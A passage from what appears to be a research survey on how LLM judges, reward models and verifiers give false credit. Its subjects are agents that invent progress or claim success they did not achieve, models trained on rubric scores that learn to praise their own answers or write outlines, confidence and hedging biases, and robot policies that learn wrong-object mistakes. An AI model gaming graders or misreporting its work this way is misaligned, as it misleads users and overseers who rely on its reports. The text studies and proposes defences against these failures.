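With the original reasoning, the judges wrongly accepted between 6% (o4-mini) and 42% (Pixtral-12B) of failed attempts. The low rates for OpenAI's newer models may slightly understate their errors, because GPT-5 supplied the labels for 500 of the attempts. GPT-4o accepted 29%, and invented progress raised this by 27 percentage points. Rewriting the same content in a more confident tone typically raised error rates by only 5 to 10 points. Advani's rewritten closings changed both the tone and the claim, so they could not separate these effects. The web results suggest that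 a false statement about what happened misleads judges more than a confident tone does.

The same weakness appeared without any rewriting afterwards. The researchers ran two web agents with the same underlying model on 50 tasks and told one to reason confidently and describe problems as minor. The two agents succeeded about equally often, but GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 22.9 points.

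Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress on GPT-4o from 27 points to 18. For Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, the effect fell from 7.5 points to 3. Removing the reasoning altogether prevents this kind of manipulation, but it also lowered the share of real successes that o4-mini recognised by about 13 points. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that such measures mostly make judges stricter, without making them much better at telling real progress from invented.

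### Web and phone agents in ordinary use

Judges also make mistakes on attempts that have not been rewritten. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared judges' verdicts on web agents with expert labels and found that at least 30% of the attempts each judge called successful had failed (a precision of 70% or less). *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) identified invented content in agents' final responses as a main cause of such errors.

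Newer judges are more cautious. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which uses the *AgentRewardBench* labels, language models that write out their verdicts had a precision of 77% to 89% but recognised only 35% to 65% of the real successes. Such judges suit a developer who is collecting training examples and does not mind discarding good attempts, but they would badly underestimate an agent's success rate.

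Phone agents give judges clearer evidence, because screenshots often show the result. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected human labels for 931 attempts and tested six judging methods with five models. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The most accurate combination used Gemini 3 Flash with the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots per attempt, but not its reasoning. Judges can therefore do well without the agent's reasoning if they see enough screenshots. When GPT-5-mini had only three screenshots, adding the reasoning raised its accuracy from 87.3% to 88.9%.

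Whether judges gave too much credit or too little depended on the model. Wang and colleagues looked at attempts that at least four of five methods misjudged. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of these 78 errors gave credit for failed attempts, often because the task was only partly completed or the result broke a condition such as choosing the nearest car park. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 errors denied credit for completed tasks. The most common cause was relying too much on the last screenshot, which led judges to overlook a task that the agent had completed earlier.

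### Judges that see only the final reply

Some developers show the judge only the user's request and the agent's reply. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested what a judge misses when it sees only these, using a simulated support desk where a script handles every case correctly. A program then inserted a single fault into copies of these runs, such as issuing a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. The resulting set had 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged.

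The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which saw only the request and reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in those four types. It received the same text for each faulty run and its clean original, so it could not tell them apart and flagged the originals equally often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the originals from the flag rate on the faults. A judge that flags both at the same rate scores 0, and a perfect judge would score 1.

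When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. The instructions also mattered. A version that saw every step but was told to judge the reply scored 0.69 and caught only 6 of 50 cases where the agent had used the wrong tool.

The judge could check the agent's steps and still miss an invented claim. In another 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure correctly, but the program added one of four invented promises or claims to its reply. In one run, the added claim was that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although the records didn't mention one. The judge went through all six steps, found the procedure correct and reported no fault with a confidence of 0.92. The judge caught an apology with a voucher in all 8 runs that included it, but caught the other three additions in only 1 of 42 runs.

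Mohammadi also used the 14-billion-parameter model as the agent in 60 cases. A rule-based checker found faults in 13, all because the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of them. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a resolution. The sample is small and covers only one model, but these 7 cases match the failure that concerns Advani, in which an agent leaves a job unfinished and writes a final message that suggests it is done.

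A stronger model with more specific instructions can judge agents' claims much more accurately. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the coding agents' reports and the records of their work, and asked it to compare each claim with the evidence. The prompt drew on a list of common problems, such as citing a test that had checked something else. On 419 reports, the model's macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93%. It scored about 80% when asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

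This result does not directly contradict Advani's. Yang and colleagues labelled a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted or did not support it, and left out claims that the records could not settle. The judge therefore had the evidence it needed. Tau2-bench's labels depend on the final state of the database, which a judge has to infer from the conversation and tool calls. Advani's judges were also much older models, and nobody is known to have repeated the tau2-bench test with current ones.

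### Detectors that count words

Advani proposes a much simpler alternative to a judge, a small classifier. Unlike a prompted judge, it learns from labelled attempts, including examples of false success. It counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words, giving less weight to those that appear in many attempts. A standard statistical model then learns which counts are associated with false success.

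On tau2-bench tasks outside the training data, the detectors had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. On AppWorld, where the detector counted software calls instead of words, the best AUROC was 0.95, but the task there was to separate false successes from honest failures.

Advani also compared the detector with the best judge as a way to choose attempts for human review:

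| Share of attempts flagged | Detector: false successes found | Detector: flags that were correct | Judge: false successes found | Judge: flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

Advani concludes from these figures that the detector finds four to eight times as many false successes for the same amount of review. However, the figures imply that the detector and the judge were tested on different mixtures of attempts. The share of false successes in a test set equals the share of attempts flagged, times the share of flags that were correct, divided by the share of false successes found. In the 10% row, this gives 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or 7%, for the detector and 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or 45%, for the judge. If 45% of attempts are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of attempts can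 find only 22% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on the mixture, so comparing 0.83 with 0.64 is fairer, and the detector still does better.

The labels may also have made the detector's task easier. Advani chose the false successes, but not the true ones, by the wording of their closing messages, so the wording alone could help separate them. Two checks suggest that this does not fully explain the detector's performance. Removing the 30 most useful words and phrases lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and a detector that never saw the closing message reached 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one that saw only the closing message. Both figures come from random splits, in which the same tasks can appear in training and testing.

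The detectors transfer well to new model families but poorly to new domains. When Advani left one model family out of training, the average AUROC on that family was still above 0.9. A detector trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, reached only about 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised this to 0.83 for the simplest detector. A company would therefore need its own labelled failures before it could use a detector.

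An agent could also learn to avoid the words that a detector looks for. The rewriting test turned 50 honest failures into false claims of success, and the detector classified 10 of them as false successes. Advani counts those 10 as errors, but the detector was right about them and missed the other 40.

### A verifier trained on coding attempts

Developers of coding agents often generate several solutions to a problem and use a trained reward model, or verifier, to choose one. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) used correct and incorrect attempts to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an attempt was correct. An attempt's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of both answers.

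The verifier's input included the agent's thoughts, its actions and their results, and the final patch (the change to the code). Only the patch determines whether the solution works. To find out which parts the verifier used, the researchers trained versions with some of them missing. Each version chose one of 26 attempts at each of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified.

| Verifier's input | Accuracy on single attempts | Problems solved by the chosen attempt |
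|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Same, without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies heavily on the agent's thoughts and can favour them over the patch, but their table supports a weaker conclusion. Removing the thoughts lowered the score by 1.4 percentage points, or about 7 problems, while removing the whole trajectory lowered it by 5.2 points. Most of that larger drop came from losing the actions and their results, which can include useful evidence such as test output. The researchers did not train a version without the patch, so the comparison cannot show whether the verifier depended more on the thoughts or the patch.

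The paper also examines attention, a measure of how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. In one incorrect attempt that the verifier had accepted, two passages had the highest average attention when it answered "yes". One was the agent's closing summary, a list that began "Successfully reproduced the issue", and the other began "Great! The fix works." The trained verifier was clearly attending to completion cues, although high attention does not prove that a passage changed the answer. Removing or rewriting those lines would have been a more direct test.

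Combining the verifier with tests that run the code worked better than either method alone. The verifier first selected the most promising attempts, and the tests then ranked them, with the verifier's score breaking ties. This solved 51.0% of the problems, compared with 42.8% for the verifier alone and 43.7% for the tests alone. Always picking the best of the 26 attempts would have solved 64.4%.

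Later researchers have responded to this finding in different ways, but none is known to have repeated the ablation. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) cites it as the reason for hiding the trajectory from all five scorers tested. Three were prompted judges, one ran generated tests, and one compared the patches with each other; none was a trained verifier. When a judge that saw only the problem and the patch chose among 16 attempts by one model, the chosen patches solved 37.1% of the problems, compared with 22.6% for a random choice. A checklist written by an agent that had explored the code raised this to 40.6%. The researchers did not test the same judges with the trajectory included, so the benefit of hiding it is unknown.

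*SWE-World* (2026) trains a reward model to predict the results of unit tests on the final patch before giving a verdict. It does this instead of classifying whole trajectories, partly because verifiers that do so can be sensitive to long and noisy input. *SWE-Critix* (2026) still gives its verifier the full trajectory, but trains it to explain its decision before giving a verdict and rewards verdicts that match real test results. Such training could make a verifier rely less on an agent's claims if the data include enough failed attempts in which the agent confidently claimed success.

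## Reward models for written answers: confident endings and self-praise

Many reward models score a single written answer, such as an explanation or a derivation, with no record of tool calls to check it against. A careful reader could still see whether an answer contains the derivation it claims to contain, whereas confirming a refund mentioned in an airline agent's message requires outside evidence. Yet judges sometimes give full marks to answers that only describe the content they should supply.

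Developers often score open-ended answers with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for the question. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, calculate the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if an LLM judge decides that the criterion applies and 0 if not. Negative weights penalise mistakes. For a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature, one criterion gives 10 points for stating that the pH changes, another gives 9 for mentioning that the ionisation of water absorbs heat, and a third gives 4 for noting that a pH value needs a temperature beside it. If these were the whole rubric, an answer that met the first two would score 19/23, or 0.83. An answer that only said it had covered both points would get the same score if the judge believed it.

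### Answers that praise themselves

Wang and colleagues trained models on rubric scores. The models first learned to imitate answers by a larger model, which was given the rubric and told to maximise its score. They then went through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps, 75.2% of their answers to science questions contained phrases that referred to the rubric or vouched for the answer's correctness, structure or length.

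One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probabilities of a physical system's states. One model listed the parts of the derivation in order, wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave the answer a perfect 1.000. A differently trained model supplied actual formulas and scored 0.648.

The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers under new instructions, which ruled out credit for bare claims and required a supporting quotation for each content criterion. The mean score over all 4,096 answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Only 3,082 answers were regraded, so their scores fell by about 0.57 on average. A program that checked the quotations accounted for only 0.018 of the overall drop. The judge could therefore detect most of the missing content when it was instructed to look for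 it.

Models that were instead first trained to match the larger model's word probabilities on their own answers rarely praised themselves. The phrase search flagged 1.7% of their answers, and regrading lowered their mean score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The other 98.3% kept their original scores, so the small drop is little evidence of whether those scores were accurate. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer to 500 held-out science questions under similar instructions. The 7-billion-parameter models from the two methods scored 0.815 and 0.829, so the large gap at step 600 may not hold for every model, checkpoint or judge.

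The Boltzmann answer also named each item that a rubric would ask for, which may have been enough to mislead the judge without the self-praise. In another run, where the larger model was not told to maximise its score, the trained model began to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmentation, it wrote instructions such as "provide a quantitative example and a clear final answer", and the judge awarded 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. These outlines mostly told the reader what to write and did not claim to have met the criteria, so a judge can give false credit without any self-praise.

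Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, treated self-praise as a form of reward hacking, behaviour that raises the reward without improving the work. They examined answers with unusually high rewards from early training runs and built a filter for two patterns: praise for the user's question at the start, and praise for the answer itself, such as a note calling it well structured and comprehensive. An answer with either pattern scored zero, whatever its other merits. Huang and colleagues report that this defence prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but they do not say how often self-praise occurred or how much reward it had earned. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites another observation, that models wrote long evaluations of their own answers that fooled rubric judges, but it also gives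 no rate.

A filter like this detects evaluations of the answer, so a sentence such as "Your refund is complete" would pass. A broader ban on self-assessment would also remove honest warnings, and could make answers sound more certain than they should. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) restricts the judge instead, with a prompt that forbids giving credit for length, confident wording or polish by themselves.

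Some rubrics deliberately reward a closing line. The instructions for writing criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) include an example of an optional criterion for stating "The final answer is (B)". Such a criterion has a weight of 1 or 2, compared with 5 for an essential fact. Because the letter must be correct, the criterion doesn't reward a wrong answer for sounding finished, but it gives a correct guess a little extra credit for its format.

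### Stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues came closest to testing the ending alone in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024). They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models in which one answer in each pair is better. They added a line to the end of each answer with the word "Confidence" and a random number, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. A prompt explained the scale to the reward model.

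When two answers were identical except for their confidence ratings, every reward model tested tended to score the more confident version higher. This was true of worse answers as well as better ones. When the better answer had a low confidence rating and the worse answer had a high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without the ratings. Removing the prompt that explained the rating scale weakened the bias but did not eliminate it.

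A preference for high confidence is reasonable when the answer is right, so the clearest evidence of a fault is the same preference on the worse answers. Some of those answers may still have been acceptable, since an answer can lose a comparison without being wrong. The test also compares confident endings only with doubtful ones, so it does not show whether a confident ending scores higher than no ending, and the effect could come mostly from a penalty for doubt.

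Other evidence also suggests that reward models penalize hedging. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express doubt, describes earlier work in which reward models scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones and gave hedged ones negative scores. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found the same bias against hedging in five reward models, including the top-ranked model on a newer version of RewardBench. They compared answers that began "The answer is" with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models scored direct wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

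Fein and colleagues reduced this bias against hedged answers without retraining the models. They averaged the difference between a model's activations for hedged and direct answers to find a direction, then removed the part of each activation that lay along it. Each model then scored direct wording higher on questions where it had ranked the correct answer first, and hedged wording higher where it had not. The models therefore seem to have contained some information about their own reliability that the penalty for hedging had masked.

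The bias can also affect what a policy learns to write. Leng and colleagues trained language models with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, then asked them to answer questions and state their confidence. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups. If a model states 90% confidence on 100 answers and 60 are right, the gap for that group is 0.3. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

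| Test | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with requests for confidence | Same, with corrected reward model | PPO with adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
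| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

In these results, calibration error fell on four of the six tests after ordinary PPO, although the paper concludes that ordinary PPO worsens calibration. The error rose on five of the six when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, which let the reward model reward high scores directly. The model trained with those prompts answered about 10% of the mathematics questions correctly, and its calibration error of 0.895 implies that it nearly always stated full confidence.

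For the corrected reward model, the researchers continued its training on examples in which the better answer deserves a high number and the worse answer a low one. Their other method leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the remaining text, and then uses the stated confidence to adjust the score:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score without the line, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 0. An answer that scores 1 ends up with 1.8 if it states a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.2 if it states 0.1. An answer that scores −1 ends up with −1.8 or −0.2, respectively. High confidence therefore raises the final score only when the answer scores above average. But that comparison still depends on the reward model's scores, so an answer that gets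 a high score by looking complete would gain even more by stating high confidence.

### Separating an ending from length

A closing summary also makes an answer longer, and reward models can respond to length itself. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text among the features that can change a score regardless of how helpful the answer is. An answer with a summary could therefore score higher because of the extra words and paragraph, even if the reward model gives no weight to what the summary claims.

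Fein and colleagues tested the effect of length while holding correctness fixed. For each school mathematics question, they prepared a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy version of the correct one, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. A reward model with no length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether it is concise or wordy, but none of the five they tested did. The oldest, based on a model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually scored it higher when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and favored the correct answer less often when it was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and this may have overcorrected.

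A newer reward model could therefore lower an answer's score for the length a closing sentence adds, but raise it for what the sentence claims. A comparison that did not control for length could miss the second effect entirely.

Length cannot explain the preference for high confidence, because the added lines were almost exactly the same length. It probably does not explain the penalty for hedging either. The newer models might score an answer lower because the hedge adds seven words, but the DeBERTa model tends to favour longer answers and also preferred direct wrong answers.

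No known study has added or removed only a closing claim of completion in a written answer and compared the reward model's scores for the two versions. Advani did something close to this for agents by rewriting closings. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds or removes one behaviour at a time and scores the result again, so its procedure could be used to run this test on written answers. A later section covers similar methods.

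### Opening phrases and empty answers

Judges can also accept answers with almost no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that decide whether an answer is correct by comparing it with a reference answer. Some of the answers they were given were a single punctuation mark, and others were what the paper calls "reasoning openers", such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step". According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on judges, false acceptance reached 80% to 90% in the worst cases, and the affected models included GPT-4o and Claude 4. In one training run, the policy learned on its own to write little but openers.

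An opener differs from a completion cue because it indicates that a solution will follow, not that one has been reached. Both right and wrong solutions can begin with an opener, so it barely predicts success. The judges also accepted punctuation marks, which suggests that the meaning of the phrase doesn't fully explain their errors. They may handle nearly empty answers badly because their training data included few of them, and adding examples did greatly reduce the problem. The openers are still relevant here as an extreme case of credit for the form of an answer, because a judge that was given the correct result accepted text that contained no result.

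### Scorers that grade each step

Some reward models for mathematics grade each step of a solution separately. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes these process reward models from outcome reward models, which score the whole solution, especially its final answer. In principle, grading every step could protect against a confident ending, because the last line is only one step among many.

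The protection depends on the labels. Paying people to check each step is expensive, so developers often infer the labels from outcomes. One method has a language model complete the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the correct answer. If 6 of 8 completions succeed, the step gets 0.75, even if it contains an error that the model usually repairs later. At the last step nothing remains to complete, so the label depends only on whether the final answer is right. A scorer trained on such labels may learn to judge the last step mainly by the answer, and so give a high score to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. This differs from rewarding a confident ending, because the final answer is part of the result.

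*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that scorers trained on data with more correct steps than incorrect ones give too much credit to steps that are fluent and plausible on their own. Correct steps can outnumber incorrect ones even in solutions that fail, because a wrong solution often contains many correct steps before its first serious error. If a solution goes wrong at the ninth of ten steps, for example, eight of its labels are positive.

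*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that process scores can reward fluent but incorrect solutions. Its method checks the final answer separately and centres the process scores of failed solutions, so that they get no extra credit as a group. The scores are then used only to compare failed solutions with each other. This improved results on several mathematics benchmarks, but it requires a reliable way to tell which solutions failed, and for most open-ended answers the only check available is another learned judge.

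## What happens when a policy is trained on such a reward

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more common, whether or not they completed the task. The size of this effect depends on how much the policy can change. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which lets them calculate which outcomes should become more common.

### Reweighting the starting policy

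Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the starting policy produces trajectory $\tau$, and $\pi(\tau)$ the probability under the trained policy. Training with the penalty maximises

$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,r(\tau) \;-\; \beta\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\ln\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

The left-hand sum is the average reward. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a smaller $\beta$ allows a larger change.

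The best policy multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$ and divides by a constant $Z$ so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

We can see why by solving this equation for the reward, which gives $r(\tau) = \beta\ln(\pi^*(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau)) + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the first formula cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves $\beta\ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

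Here is an invented example. A policy succeeds in 20% of its attempts, stops early in a way that looks finished in another 20%, and plainly fails in the remaining 60%. The reward model scores success highest, but it also gives false finishes a fairly high score:

| Outcome | Reward | Start | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | 20% | 44% | 70% | 88% |
| False finish | 0.7 | 20% | 29% | 26% | 12% |
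| Plain failure | 0.1 | 60% | 27% | 4% | 0.1% |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the three multipliers are 6.05, 4.06 and 1.22. Multiplying them by the starting shares gives 1.21, 0.81 and 0.73, which add up to 2.75, so the share of false finishes is 0.81/2.75, or 29%.

False finishes become more common at first because they replace plain failures. As $\beta$ falls, an outcome's share rises while its reward is above the policy's current average reward. That average starts at 0.38, below the 0.7 reward for a false finish. It reaches 0.7 when $\beta$ is about 0.36, where false finishes peak at 30%. They don't fall back to their original 20% until $\beta$ is about 0.15.

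A developer who trained with $\beta = 0.5$ would see the success rate more than double and the average score rise from 0.38 to 0.63. The developer could not tell from either figure that false finishes had also become almost 50% more common.

Now suppose the false finish scores 0.9 and success 0.7. Because the two start with equal shares, their rows in the table swap. Success still rises at first, to 29% at $\beta = 0.5$, so light training would look like an improvement. With heavier training, success falls to 12%, below where it began, and false finishes reach 88%. The average score rises throughout, even while success falls. The Reacher policy that Tien and colleagues trained, which spun its arm for a high learned reward, is an extreme case of this.

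### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a robot policy. The misleading cue in that study is apparent progress on the wrong object rather than stopping, but training should respond to the scores in the same way.

A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it was already partly open. If the robot failed the task but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, the attempt counted as a wrong-object failure. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made this mistake in 14.1%.

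The researchers trained copies of the policy on different rewards, each for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. One reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success at the end of the attempt. As a control, another was the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives the changes in percentage points, measured on 512 test scenes:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
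|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The control's 1.6-point rise is within the margin of error, and everything except the reward was the same, so the learned rewards caused the extra mistakes. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have concluded that training on Robometer had worked.

Robometer's accuracy would not have raised suspicion either. On the starting policy's attempts, its AUROC for separating successes from all failures was 0.850, but for separating successes from failures involving the wrong drawer it was only 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure was high because it is a weighted average and only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer. The other 352 were easier to separate from successes, with an AUROC of 0.914.

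Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures, and 0.32 for all attempts. As in the example with false finishes, the mistake scored slightly below success but far above average. The researchers also trained from a second starting policy and compared attempts on the same scenes before and after training. Of the attempts that had first failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

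Part of the problem was that Robometer's scores depended on whether the instruction was to open a drawer, but not on which drawer it named. When the researchers rescored the recordings with the instruction "pick up the cup", all the scores dropped to nearly zero. When the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

The reweighting rule only approximates these runs, because the training limited the size of each update instead of penalising distance from the starting policy, and it could produce movements the starting policy never made. When Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's attempts to match the increase in reward, the rule predicted a 7.2-point rise in wrong-object failures. The measured rise over eight Robometer runs was larger, at 10.2 points.

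The researchers also ran a restricted version in which the network stayed fixed and training only chose among 24 noise patterns that determine its movements. In these runs, Robometer usually scored attempts involving the wrong drawer higher than successful ones. Two runs with GRPO training then produced the same pattern as the swapped example. Wrong-object failures rose from 22 to 107 of 128 attempts, and successes fell from 22 to 8.

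### A success test that ends the episode

The Robometer paper recommends a different reward for training. The robot loses one point per step and gains the model's progress estimate, and the episode ends once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. Luo and colleagues applied this success test to 4,464 attempts from the restricted version. It classified 89% of wrong-object failures as successes, but only 73% of actual successes.

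The test also triggered earlier on mistakes, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. Opening the wrong drawer could therefore lose the robot fewer points by ending the episode sooner. On a real robot, the same test would stop the arm and record a success while the middle drawer was still closed.

When the researchers trained the original policy on this reward, success rose by 5.7 points and wrong-object failures rose by 11.1 points. The simulated episodes ran to their full length and the test affected only the reward, so the experiment does not measure any further harm from stopping the robot early.

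### Trials on a real robot

Luo and colleagues then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real Franka arm and cabinet, with no further training and 120 trials per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials and succeeded in 10.8%. The policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% and succeeded in 17.5%. Those trained on true completion opened the wrong drawer in 10.0% and succeeded in 20.0%.

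The 14.2-point difference in wrong-object failures between the two rewards has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. The size of the effect on real hardware is therefore uncertain, but each of the three Robometer policies made the mistake more often than any of the three trained on true completion.

### What an outcome competes with

A mistake that scores above the overall average does not always become more common. In a second task, a robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of almost the same colour nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so wrong stacks replaced correct stacks rather than plain failures. Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube it was.

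When the decoy was in the favoured position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct stacks 0.55, and training on Robometer raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts. When the researchers swapped the cubes, wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and correct stacks 0.73. Training then eliminated the wrong stacks because correct stacks scored higher, even though 0.52 was well above the overall average of 0.34.

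Luo and colleagues had predicted both results before training. They also correctly predicted that wrong stacks would not grow in a third arrangement, which mixed the near-red decoy with a blue one.

### A check before training

A developer can make these predictions using only attempts by the starting policy. The developer labels each attempt as a success, the suspected mistake or another failure, and scores it with the reward model. If attempts with the mistake score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make the mistake more common. The check took 120 to 512 attempts in these studies, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

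The check's prediction was correct in all nine studies that used the full training method, and the researchers had made seven of those predictions in advance. But the studies cover only two tasks, and the check requires knowing which mistake to look for and what it would replace. If the researchers had compared wrong stacks with the overall average, they would have wrongly predicted growth in the arrangement with swapped cubes.

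Labelling requires a simulator or a person to watch the videos. In the starting policy's 120 trials on the real robot, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all the trials, so the check would have given the same warning there. A developer worried about robots that stop early could label early stops as the suspected mistake, although Luo and colleagues did not try this.

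Training for less time after a warning would have made the increase in wrong-object failures smaller but would not have prevented it. When training began from the second starting policy, these failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. The success rate also rose, by 1.1 points after 10 rounds and 8.4 after 40.

### Removing the credit for the wrong object

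The researchers fix this by changing the frames that Robometer receives. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position and renders the frames again. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show it closed again and the middle drawer still shut. Robometer then scores these frames with the usual instruction.

The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. Training on this re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had encouraged the mistake, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the retrained policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

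Rendering the frames again without moving any objects did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved more than 1 mm, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, so the rule withheld the reward from nearly all of them.

Re-rendering requires a simulator during training, although the finished policy can run on a real robot. It also works only when the misleading evidence comes from an object that the program can reset. If a robot stops with the correct drawer half open, resetting the other drawers would not remove the misleading evidence, which is that the robot has stopped moving.

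### Language models and beliefs about the grader

The drawer policy could learn its mistake without any information about how the reward worked. A language model might also learn the more general strategy of predicting what its grader will reward and acting accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader.

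In one experiment, two copies of a model were trained on invented documents that made opposite claims. In one set, for example, an OpenAI grader rewards comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in code, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other set reverses these preferences. If the copy trained on the first set writes many more comprehensions than the other copy, the model is following the grader over the user. Stating both preferences matters because a model told only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing.

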